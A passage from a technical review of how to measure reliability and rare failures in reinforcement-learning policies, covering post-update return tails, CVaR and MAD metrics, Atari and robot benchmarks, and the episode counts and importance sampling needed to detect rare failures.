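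They checked this on a larger sample of 500 pairs of each kind per Brax task. For each pair they made 100 mixtures, added small Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.0003) and counted how often the return fell below 10% of the lower of the two original returns. These collapses were far rarer for pairs from the same run than for pairs from different runs. The result also held on the four Atari games, with at least 20 pairs of each kind per game.

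A fragile policy can probably be made more stable, because these paths connect it by a straight line in parameter space to steadier policies from the same run with about the same return. Rahn and colleagues built on this finding with a method that rejects updates leading to worse tails. Ordinary training passes through both stable and fragile regions without favouring the stable ones, because its objective has no term for the tail.

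### Copying a policy without its training algorithm

Reinforcement learning constantly changes its own training data and targets, which is an obvious possible cause of unstable policies. Behaviour cloning removes these changes by training a new network, with ordinary supervised learning, to give the same actions as an existing policy, the teacher.

Rahn and colleagues took five policies from each of ten TD3 runs per task to use as teachers. For each teacher, they trained a clone for a million gradient steps on the observations the run had collected up to when the teacher was taken, and saved ten versions of the clone. They then measured each version's post-update returns, using one more cloning step as the update.

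| Task | Correlation of mean returns | Correlation of LTPs |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| Ant | 0.994 | 0.763 |
| Hopper | 0.753 | 0.449 |
| Walker2D | 0.973 | 0.218 |

The clones performed about as well as their teachers, and their LTP was about as high on average. Supervised learning therefore did not produce more robust policies, which counts against the idea that the tails come mainly from the moving targets of reinforcement learning.

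The second column is harder to interpret. On HalfCheetah, a clone nearly always inherited its teacher's LTP. On Walker2D, the teacher's LTP explained only about 5% of the variation in the clones' LTPs (0.218 squared), although their mean returns agreed closely. So two policies that walk about equally well can differ greatly in how they respond to an update. Some of the mismatch is expected because the teachers' and clones' LTPs were measured with different kinds of update, but the same difference caused little mismatch on HalfCheetah.

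### How far the parameters can move

LTP measures how often a policy fails after a change of fixed size, one update. Other researchers have instead increased the size of the change until the policy fails.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and several of its variants with evolutionary algorithms on tasks that changed during training. At the end of a task, they made 64 copies of the network and added random noise to each copy's parameters, scaled to a fixed fraction of the size of each layer's weights. A policy's "neighbourhood width" is the fraction at which half of the copies can no longer solve the task. A copy solves the task if its return is at least halfway from an untrained network's return to the best method's.

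Policies trained with evolution strategies had wider neighbourhoods than policies trained with PPO, by a median factor of 3.9 across 13 settings. The factor averaged about 34 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 5.6 on MiniGrid (finding a goal in a room), 3.8 on Acrobot and 2.7 on MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill). Other definitions of width gave median factors between 2.2 and 5.7.

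The likely reason is that evolution strategies try out many noisy copies of one network in every round and move it towards the copies that did well. In effect, they maximise the average return of the noisy copies, so a policy that collapses when slightly disturbed scores badly. Results from genetic algorithms, another evolutionary method, support this explanation and suggest that a policy tolerates disturbances about as large as those in its training. Genetic algorithms keep the best individual networks and mutate them, and they also had wide neighbourhoods on three of the four kinds of task. On MountainCar, where the mutations had shrunk to almost nothing, the neighbourhoods were only a third as wide as PPO's.

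The evidence is thinner for locomotion. HalfCheetah was the only walking or running task, and Nisioti and colleagues measured only how far noise changed the robot's actions, not whether it made the robot fail. By that measure, evolution strategies were 1.3 to 1.8 times as wide as PPO under moderate noise and 1.05 to 1.35 times as wide under stronger noise. Evolution strategies also reached lower returns than PPO on HalfCheetah. On Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles that needed networks of over a million parameters, the two methods lost similar shares of their solved puzzles at one typical noise level, 6% for evolution strategies and 7% for PPO.

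Neighbourhood width is also a poor measure of rare failures, because it marks the point at which half of the copies fail, while a left tail may contain only 1% of them. A policy could have a wide neighbourhood and still fail after 1 in 100 small disturbances.

The effect on return also depends on the direction of the change. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted how the average return varied as they changed the parameters of PPO agents in 27 environments, including the MuJoCo robots and 12 Atari games. In random directions, the return often fell gradually. Along the estimated gradient, the direction in which training moves, they frequently found cliffs, where the return held steady or rose briefly and then dropped sharply. A2C, an older algorithm, often went over these cliffs, while PPO, which limits how much each update changes the policy, tended to avoid them.

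Sullivan and colleagues' plots of Breakout show a large, smooth peak, although Rahn and colleagues found that Breakout scores varied strongly after one update. The two results are compatible because averaging can smooth out large differences between individual games. Each point in the plots is an average over at least 200,000 steps of play, whereas each score in a post-update distribution comes from a single game.

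*Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) found a similar difference between directions in flow policies, which produce an action by gradually transforming random noise. It moved a pretrained policy various distances along the critic's gradient, with no further training. Short moves preserved the policy's success rate, and longer ones sharply reduced it. A move in a random direction had to be about 100 times as long to change the actions by the same amount, and even then it did less damage than the move along the gradient.

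Nisioti and colleagues found a different result for PPO. They moved each policy along the path it actually took while learning the next task, and compared this with random moves of the same length. The median ratio was 1.00, so PPO's own path was as dangerous as a random one. However, that path combined very many updates, and much of it may have been random drift. A single gradient is a more concentrated change, so researchers who use random noise instead of real updates to save compute could underestimate how often an update causes a collapse.

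### From updates to deployed policies

All of these experiments change the policy's parameters. Once a robot is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, and the disturbances come from uneven ground, noisy sensors or worn motors. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with small post-update tails may also cope better with such disturbances, and they call the phenomenon a "potential driver of instability" when policies move from simulators to real robots. They did not test this. Their simulations had no noise, so each unmodified policy had only one return and no failure rate to compare with its LTP.

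The link is plausible because an update and a weak motor both slightly change how the robot acts. If a gait is so close to falling that a tiny change in its actions tips it over, the source of the change may hardly matter. In the close comparison of two Hopper policies with similar mean returns, the fragile one had a curved, sometimes faster gait that looked unsteady, while the stable one hopped upright.

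A training update shifts the policy's response consistently in every situation, while sensor noise varies from moment to moment, and a good controller can correct for a random push at the next step. Updates may therefore be a better model of a lasting change, such as a worn motor, than of noise.

LTP also depends on how the network stores its behaviour, which no outside disturbance can affect. The networks in Rahn and colleagues' study used ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. If all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias are multiplied by 10, and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the network's actions stay the same. But the unit's output is now ten times as large, so the same noise on its outgoing weights changes the action ten times as much. The original and rescaled networks would behave identically in any environment, but their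 returns could have different tails after noise is added to their parameters. Nisioti and colleagues scaled their noise to the size of the weights for this reason. The weak correlation between Walker2D teachers and their clones suggests that this problem also occurs in practice.

Testing this link would require measuring, for the same policies, the left-tail probability (LTP) after updates and the frozen policy's failure rate under realistic noise. A strong correlation between the two across several hundred policies with similar mean returns would support the link.

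Post-update tails matter more directly when the parameters do change, as when a robot continues to learn while in use. They also matter at the end of every training run, because the last saved policy is the result of a random update. If the policy just before it had an LTP of 10%, there was a 10% chance of saving a collapsed policy, although a few test rollouts would normally reveal the collapse.

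Compressing a network also changes all of its parameters at once. Developers often store parameters with fewer digits so that the network runs on cheaper hardware. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) tested this on language models trained to act as agents. Rounding each parameter to four bits reduced success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop, to below 10%, even for policies trained to withstand such changes.

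## How returns vary when a finished policy is run many times

A policy's parameters stop changing when training ends, but its return can still vary between rollouts. Researchers have measured this variation on many of the same locomotion tasks and Atari games that Rahn and colleagues used to study updates. Most reported the width of the return distribution and a few reported the average of the worst returns, but skewness figures are much rarer.

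### Separate measures for dispersion and risk

Chan and colleagues split variability into dispersion (the width of a distribution) and risk (the weight and extent of its lower tail). For a frozen policy, they measure dispersion by the interquartile range (IQR) of the returns and risk by the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the returns. They prefer the IQR to the median absolute deviation because it suits skewed distributions better. They added CVaR because the IQR excludes the tails.

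Variability tends to grow with the size of the returns, so they divide both measures by the policy's median return. For the three example policies, with CVaR at the 5% level and ties handled as Acerbi and Tasche recommend, this gives:

| Policy | IQR ÷ median | 5% CVaR ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-collapse | 0 | 0.80 |
| Even-spread | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Rare-windfall | 0 | 1.00 |

The rare-collapse policy ties for the best dispersion and has the worst risk, which is the kind of difference the split should reveal.

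But dividing by the median hides differences in how much policies typically earn. A policy that earns 100 in every episode gets a perfect risk score of 1.00, even if other policies earn 1,000 on the same task. Ordinary CVaR would rank that policy last. The division is also misleading when returns are negative, as in Reacher, a task that penalizes a robot arm for its distance from a target. With a median of −5, a CVaR of −10 becomes 2 and a CVaR of −20 becomes 4, so the worse tail gets the higher score.

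Because returns on different tasks have different scales, Chan and colleagues rank the algorithms on each task and average the ranks rather than the measures themselves. This keeps one task from dominating the average, but it discards the size of the differences. An algorithm that loses 1% of its return in bad episodes and one that loses 90% may be only one rank apart.

Chan and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether two algorithms really differ. The test assumes that the algorithms are interchangeable, so that it would not matter which of them produced a given training run. It pools the runs, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the difference in average rank. After 10,000 such shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. Five algorithms make ten pairs, and testing that many would produce some false alarms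 by chance, so Chan and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among the differences accepted as real.

### High medians and poor reliability

Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on MuJoCo tasks: REINFORCE (an early policy-gradient method), DDPG (the predecessor of TD3), PPO, TD3 and SAC. They mention seven tasks but list six: Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker2D. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task for two million steps, then ran the last checkpoint of each run for 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. For six tasks, that makes 900 policies and 27,000 rollouts.

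SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but both ranked relatively poorly on dispersion and risk after training. These measures are relative to the median, so larger returns alone do not explain the poor rankings. The tuning may have contributed, since Chan and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings for final performance rather than consistency. Some of the weaker algorithms may also have ranked well because their returns were consistently low.

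The Atari comparison used existing training data for DQN and three of its descendants, C51, Rainbow and IQN, on 60 games with five training runs per game. Each final policy ran for 125,000 steps, so the number of games played per policy depended on how long each one lasted. Rainbow had a significantly higher median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, in some cases significantly.

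These rankings may not carry over to other tasks. In *A2Perf*, Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues (2025) applied the same measures to a simulated four-legged robot and found that PPO was more stable during training, but SAC produced more consistent gaits after training. Chan and colleagues recommend looking at each task separately and, where possible, testing on the task of interest.

### One or two rollouts out of 30

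Chan and colleagues' paper does not state the CVaR level used for its published rankings. The best clue is Hugging Face's *rl reliability*, a program that runs their code with a default level of 5% and divides by the median. If the rankings used the same level, each policy's risk score depended on the worst 5% of 30 rollouts. That is 1.5 rollouts, so in practice the score depended on only the lowest one or two returns.

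A single policy's score is therefore very noisy. The rare-collapse policy has a 74% chance of completing 30 rollouts without a collapse, in which case its 5% CVaR would be measured as 1,000 instead of 800. Chan and colleagues recommend ranking algorithms by their median result on each task, which limits how much 30 training runs help. If an algorithm produced the rare-collapse policy in all 30 runs, about eight copies would show a collapse and 22 would not, so the median CVaR would still be 1,000. The published rankings are better evidence about failures that occur in perhaps one episode in ten than about rarer ones.

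Readers may be able to recalculate the rankings at another level. The MuJoCo data are available for download, according to *RL Reliability Metrics*, Google Research's page for the original code, but Google archived the project in August 2024.

### Atari scores with two peaks

Two summary numbers can also hide the shape of the distribution. Clary and colleagues trained A2C, ACKTR and a version of PPO on five Atari games (Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with ten random seeds each, then had every finished policy play 100 games. They used a version of the emulator that does not repeat actions at random, so much of the variation probably came from the policies' own random choice of actions.

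On Q\*bert, the score distributions of individual A2C policies had two peaks. The mean score was 2,425 (standard error 54), but scores near the mean were among the rarest. The other two algorithms did not produce this pattern on Q\*bert, so Clary and colleagues concluded that the game was probably not the cause. Left-tail probability (LTP) can be unreliable for distributions with two peaks.

The distribution of scores in Space Invaders also had two peaks, but only after Clary and colleagues combined the scores from all ten seeds. These peaks reflect differences between policies, so someone who runs only one of those policies would not see both.

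On Breakout, the PPO policies' scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level of the game. The mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. The standard error measures uncertainty about the mean and shrinks as the number of games grows. If it was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score was about 3.2 × √1,000, or 101.

Wide distributions also distort the choice of a policy. Some researchers train several policies and keep the one with the highest single score, which favours variable policies over good ones. Among the three example policies, this rule would pick the rare-windfall policy whenever one of its episodes earned 1,980. Choosing by the highest average has a milder version of this problem, since the winner was probably lucky. Clary and colleagues suggest running the chosen policy again and reporting the new scores. They also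 recommend publishing the whole distribution, which takes little extra work because it needs only more games and no more training.

### Measured skewness of frozen policies

*Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roibu, 2019), a master's dissertation at the University of Sheffield, tabulates skewness and kurtosis for finished Atari policies. It compares DQN with a deep SARSA network, which updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the one that looks best. Roibu trained both with the original DQN paper's settings and with modified ones, then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes.

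| Game | Agent | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | SARSA, original settings | 29.7 | 28.5 | 12.4 | 0.62 | 3.21 |
| Breakout | DQN, modified | 26.3 | 25 | 10.3 | 0.71 | 3.48 |
| Breakout | DQN, original | 21.0 | 20 | 7.8 | 0.78 | 3.89 |
| Breakout | SARSA, modified | 19.1 | 18 | 7.4 | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| Seaquest | SARSA, modified | 1,135 | 1,140 | 214 | −0.43 | 2.96 |
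| Seaquest | SARSA, original | 390 | 380 | 117 | 0.14 | 2.76 |
| Seaquest | DQN, modified | 68.5 | 60 | 42.5 | 0.84 | 4.00 |
| Seaquest | DQN, original | 59.9 | 60 | 37.0 | 0.74 | 3.36 |

Seven of the eight skewness values are positive, so the longer tail was usually on the high side. The exception is the best Seaquest agent, and even its left tail was short. A score of 0 would have been 5.3 standard deviations below the agent's mean, and each game with that score would have added about 0.8 to the kurtosis. Since the kurtosis was 2.96, the agent can have scored 0 in at most three of its 1,000 games.

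All of these agents played badly. The original DQN paper reported average scores of 401 on Breakout and 5,286 on Seaquest. Both of Roibu's DQN agents for Seaquest did worse than random play. Time limits on the computer interrupted training every two or three days, and each interruption erased the replay buffer. The table is therefore weak evidence about the tails of strong Atari agents' returns.

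It does show skewness falling as play improves. On Breakout, the higher an agent's mean return, the lower its skewness, and the same is nearly true on Seaquest. This fits the earlier suggestion that the positive skewness in Rahn and colleagues' humanoid tasks came from weak policies.

Roibu's results on simpler tasks make this clearer. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point for each step until it swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height, and a return of −500 means it ran out of time. The best agent averaged −87 with a skewness of −3.14. The worst averaged −488 with a median of −500, and its skewness was +3.87 because its few successes were the outliers. MountainCar fits this pattern less well, since its two best agents had a positive skewness of about 0.7.

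The clearest left tail among the stronger agents was in CartPole, where the agent earns one point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 500. One DQN agent had a median of 500, a mean of 464, a standard deviation of 101 and a skewness of −2.77. A policy that reached 500 in about 90% of episodes and dropped the pole after about 150 steps in the rest would have similar statistics. The agent's kurtosis of 9.44 supports this reading because it is close to 8.67, the minimum for that skewness, which only two-valued distributions reach. Another DQN agent scored 500 in all 1,000 episodes, so its skewness was undefined.

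### Ant and HalfCheetah under five kinds of noise

Flageat and colleagues used many more rollouts per policy than Chan and colleagues did for MuJoCo. They ran each final policy 256 times on the Brax versions of Ant and HalfCheetah, with ten training runs per algorithm. The basic setting had random starting positions. Four further settings also added noise to the actions, the observations, the rewards or the policy's parameters. The noise was the same during training and evaluation.

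The table compares SAC and TD3 with evolution strategies (ES) and R-ES, a variant of ES that also rewards consistency during training. It shows the MAD of the returns, averaged over training runs with the interquartile mean.

| Task | Noise | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Starting position only | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ant | Actions | 119.2 | 107.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ant | Observations | 56.3 | 143.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
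| Ant | Rewards | 78.3 | 79.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ant | Parameters | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Starting position only | 150.9 | 100.3 | 154.1 | 100.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Actions | 210.0 | 139.4 | 182.3 | 134.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Observations | 279.7 | 229.9 | 192.7 | 126.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Rewards | 206.9 | 141.1 | 184.3 | 129.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Parameters | 125.8 | 174.5 | 200.3 | 135.0 |

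Flageat and colleagues conclude that evolution strategies (ES) give more reproducible policies under every kind of noise, which is true on Ant but not on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, plain ES had a higher MAD than TD3 in four of the five settings, and SAC had the lowest MAD under parameter noise.

A low MAD also doesn't mean that a policy is good, since a policy can perform consistently badly. With parameter noise on Ant, R-ES had a MAD of zero but a mean return of only 6, compared with about 5,000 in most other settings.

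The MAD can also be tiny when some episodes go badly wrong. Flageat and colleagues did not tabulate standard deviations directly, but one can work them out from the scores in their appendix. For Ant with only the starting position varying, this gives:

| Algorithm | Mean | Median | MAD | IQR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 7,437 | 1.7 | 89 | 773 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 5,058 | 0.7 | 153 | 799 |
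| ES | 5,306 | 5,312 | 0.3 | 25 | 52 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 5,161 | 0.1 | 15 | 20 |

The last two columns are approximate because the published scores combine ten training runs. Even so, SAC's standard deviation is about 450 times its MAD, whereas the ratio is 1.5 for a normal distribution. Its mean is also 168 below its median, which suggests the outliers are low returns. A policy that earned 7,437 in 95.5% of episodes and half as much in the other 4.5% would have the same mean, median and standard deviation. So the SAC policy is probably a trained counterpart of the rare-collapse policy, although only the individual returns could confirm it.

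### The lower confidence bound

Flageat and colleagues' lower confidence bound is the mean return minus α times the MAD. For the rare-collapse policy, the bound is 990 at any α, so increasing α adds no penalty for the collapses. Flageat and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with the median when there are few rollouts. This raises the policy's score to 1,000, the highest of the three example policies, because the collapses don't affect the median either.

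In more realistic cases, the MAD is small but not zero, and a large α then penalises almost entirely harmless variation between successful episodes. Suppose the returns of successful episodes are uniformly distributed between 990 and 1,010, while 1% of episodes earn 0. The MAD is about 5, so with α = 100 the bound falls by about 500. It would fall by about as much for a policy with the same successes and no collapses.

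The Ant results have the same problem. The MADs were so small that Flageat and colleagues used α = 2,000 to give them a noticeable effect on the score. When only the starting position varies, this penalty lowers SAC's score from 7,269 to 3,646 and ES's from 5,306 to 4,627, which puts ES ahead. SAC loses that much even though its MAD is less than two points. With the standard deviation instead of the MAD and α = 2, SAC stays ahead, at 5,722 against 5,202. ES overtakes it only when α exceeds about 2.7.

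Flageat and colleagues say that the alternative measures show similar trends at a different scale. But the choice of measure can change which algorithm ranks first, and the same α can mean different things in different settings. With action noise added, α = 2,000 gives SAC a score of about −232,000. Using the standard deviation does penalize a policy that sometimes collapses, but it would apply the same penalty to a policy that occasionally gets unusually high returns.

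The MAD is still used elsewhere. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of benchmark tasks for controlling chemical processes, pairs a performance measure such as the median return with a measure of spread such as the MAD or the standard deviation. The median return of the rare-collapse policy would be 1,000 ± 0 with the MAD and 1,000 ± 99.5 with the standard deviation.

### Tail measures in cyber defence

Most benchmarks don't measure reliability. Uchendu and colleagues compared their own benchmark with 11 others and judged that only one of those, Safety Gym, measures it.

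*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) applies Chan and colleagues' measures to agents that defend simulated computer networks. Bates and colleagues trained each agent 25 times and ran every final policy for 1,000 episodes. They report a CVaR level of 5%, so each policy's tail estimate is the average return of its worst 50 or so episodes.

Bates and colleagues tested whether simple rewards produce better defenders than the usual ones, which combine many penalties. Policies trained on different rewards have returns on different scales, so the researchers scored every policy by the average number of compromised machines per step. Lower scores are better, so the bad tail is the upper one. The table shows their PPO results for MiniCAGE, a faster version of an earlier, single-agent challenge in the series that Silva used.

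| Reward during training | Mean | Best 5% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 when the network is secure | 1.29 | 0.97 | 3.11 |
| +1 when secure, −1 when the attacker disrupts the key server | 1.35 | 0.97 | 2.93 |
| Standard detailed reward | 1.41 | 1.06 | 2.02 |
| −1 when the attacker disrupts the key server | 2.77 | 1.85 | 3.64 |

The simplest positive reward gave the best average, but its worst 5% of episodes were about 50% worse than those under the standard reward. Its distribution was also more lopsided, with the worst episodes 1.82 above the mean and the best 0.32 below it (lower is better), compared with 0.61 and 0.35 for the standard reward. Attackers disrupted the key server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03, but gained privileged access to important machines much less often.

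Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards give lower-risk policies. Their results in a second simulator, Yawning Titan, agree with this conclusion. The reward with both +1 and −1 had a worst-5% score of 2.16 there, while the detailed rewards scored about 6.5. However, the tail figures for MiniCAGE contradict the conclusion. This conflict would not have been visible from means alone, which supports their recommendation that other researchers publish CVaR for finished policies.

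### Robot manipulation

Researchers who test robot arms have fewer rollouts because each one takes time on a physical machine. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that comparisons often rest on 10 to 60 trials and that the usual measure is whether the robot completed the task. Their test, N-SCORE, lets an evaluator stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

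The test works with any score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with the new policy and one with the old, the evaluator multiplies X by

1 + ξ × (new score − old score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts using earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, a success for the new policy and a failure for the old one multiply X by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. If the new policy is no better on average, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An evaluator who stops at 20 and declares the new policy better therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

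N-SCORE compares only means. If someone rescaled the returns of the rare-collapse and even-spread policies to lie between 0 and 1, the test would detect no difference between them after any number of trials, except by false alarm. Because the test can finish after few trials, evaluators may also stop before they see a rare failure. On Ant, it separated SAC from TD3 after 13 rollouts of each. A policy that collapses in 1% of episodes has an 88% chance of showing no collapse in 13 rollouts.

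A test of means can still compare failure rates if each trial scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Snyder and colleagues argue for finer scores, because a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves would both count as failures. Partial credit also requires fewer trials. In a simulated fruit-moving task, the test needed 10 trials per policy with partial credit and 46 with only success or failure recorded. But partial credit can hide a serious failure near the end, much as the return does in Walker2D. A robot that completes six of seven equally weighted steps and then drops a dish would score 0.86.

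There is almost no published evidence on skewness in robot manipulation. Snyder and colleagues used more than 4,500 rollouts on real robots and 2,000 in simulation and plotted some of the distributions, but they did not test skewness or any other measure of the tail. For tasks scored only as success or failure, skewness would add little because the success rate already determines it. The skewness of partial-credit scores could reveal more, and researchers could calculate it from existing rollouts. Some of the real-robot comparisons used 50 rollouts per policy, and the skewness of a sample that size cannot go below −6.86.

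## How many episodes it takes to see a rare failure

Fifty rollouts are a large test for a real robot, but a policy that passes all 50 could still fail in more than 5% of episodes. If a policy fails with probability p, independently in each episode, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent fails in 1% of episodes, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.74 in 30 independent episodes and 0.37 in 100. An evaluator needs 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

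The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any rate that would produce such a test less than 5% of the time. The limit is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact solution for small medical trials.

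| Episodes | Chance of missing a 1% failure | Highest plausible rate after no failures | Relative standard error at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% | 315% |
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% | 182% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% | 31% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.03% | 10% |

If some test episodes fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. One failure in 100 episodes gives a limit of 4.7%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this limit, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, to certify reinforcement learning policies. A policy passes only if the bound is below the highest acceptable failure rate. With 90% confidence and a maximum rate of 5%, a policy needs 45 episodes with no failures to pass, or 77 episodes with one failure.

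Measuring a failure rate takes many more episodes than detecting a failure. The last column of the table gives the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the true rate, √((1 − p)/(np)). At a failure rate of 1%, a test of 1,000 episodes contains ten failures on average, but anything from four to 16 is plausible. Reducing the relative error to 10% at that rate takes 9,900 episodes, or about a week of continuous running for a robot that needs a minute per episode. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the same precision takes about a million episodes. When comparing two policies, an evaluator needs about 2,300 episodes of each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level.

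### What this does to skewness and CVaR

Sample skewness is still noisy with 1,000 episodes. The rare-collapse policy has a true skewness of −9.85, but a test with four collapses gives −15.7 and one with 16 gives −7.7.

The 10% CVaR is the average of the worst tenth of returns. In a 100-episode test, that is the average of the ten lowest returns, and the 1% CVaR is the single lowest return. The table shows the possible results for the rare-collapse policy.

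| Collapses in 100 episodes | Chance | 10% CVaR | 5% CVaR | 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 900 | 800 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| 3 | 6% | 700 | 400 | 0 |
| True value | | 900 | 800 | 0 |

The standard error of the 10% CVaR is about 100, as large as the difference between the true value and a perfect score. At the 5% level, the even-spread policy has the better true CVaR (890.5), but the rare-collapse policy would have the higher estimate in 37% of tests. The 1% estimate is also too high on average, because it can be above the true value but never below it.

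### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Random testing can take more episodes than training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand, starting each episode from one of about 60 million poses. They counted an episode as a failure if the head dropped below 0.7 metres. Training took just under 300,000 episodes. The median of the five agents they tested failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test of 300,000 episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of finding no failures.

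They also trained agents to drive in a racing simulator, where the starting condition was the track's shape and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The median driving agent failed about once in 1,000 episodes.

To find failures faster, they trained a second model to predict them. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so the predictor learned from episodes recorded during training, when the agent was weaker. It estimated the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. For the humanoid, they used the last 200,000 or so training episodes and left out the earliest stage, when the agent fell very often.

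The search then drew 10,000 starting poses (1,000 tracks for the driving agent), ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Task | Episodes to a failure, random testing | Episodes to a failure, with predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

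All figures are medians over five agents. The search needed 65 to 250 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in driving, and 2,100 to 3,800 times fewer for the humanoid. The humanoid's saving in computing time was smaller. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the search took six minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A simpler method was to rerun the starting poses that had made the agent fall during training, most recent first. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. It found none for one agent, which had learned to handle all of those poses but could still fall from others.

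### Importance sampling, step by step

The search is designed to pick difficult starting conditions, so how quickly it finds a failure is not a measure of how often failures occur. Importance sampling corrects for that choice.

Suppose 1% of a robot's starting poses are awkward. The robot falls in 10% of episodes that start from an awkward pose and never falls from an ordinary one, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. An evaluator can estimate this rate as follows:

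1. Draw half of the test episodes from awkward poses and half from ordinary ones.
2. Give each episode a weight, equal to the normal probability of its type of pose divided by the probability in the test. Awkward poses get 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and ordinary ones get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.
3. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by the total number of episodes.

In 1,000 episodes, about 50 of the 500 awkward starts end in a fall. Weighting each fall by 0.02 gives an estimated fall rate of 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, with a relative standard error of 14%. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would contain one fall on average and have a relative standard error of about 100%. Ordinary testing would need around 53,000 episodes to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

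Uesato and colleagues used the predicted failure probability f of each pose, because their poses did not fall into two distinct types. They drew poses from the usual distribution and ran each with probability √f, so a pose with f = 0.01 was ten times as likely to be run as one with f = 0.0001. They weighted each failure by 1/√f and used a scaling factor to correct for the skipped poses. They proved that the square root minimises the variance of the estimate if the predictions are exact.

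To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, this method needed 750 driving episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to include every common way of failing.

The method also helped choose between policies. Among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, 36 had not failed by the end of a random evaluation of 500,000 episodes, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so keeping the last version would have been a poor choice.

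### When weaker agents fail differently

The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictions of how often the final agent fails can all be wrong by the same factor, because only the relative risk of different starting conditions affects the search and the estimate. But if training removes the weaker agents' failures and leaves or creates others, the predictor may direct the test to the wrong starting conditions.

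Suppose the robot in the example also falls in 0.1% of episodes that start from ordinary poses. The true failure rate is then 0.199%. The chance that none of the test's 500 ordinary starts ends in a fall is 61%, and the estimate then stays near 0.1%, half the true rate. If one of them does end in a fall, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.3%. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but a single test will usually understate the risk.

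The error can also be invisible in the data. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) proved this for a system that fails when a normally distributed input is either very high or very low, while the evaluator samples only around the high values. Suppose the input is standard normal and the system fails above 4 and below −3.6, so that the true failure probability is about 0.019%, mostly from the low side. An evaluator who samples from a normal distribution centred on 4 will practically never see a value below −3.6 and will report about 0.003%. The calculated standard error will look small because the observed failures are consistent with each other.

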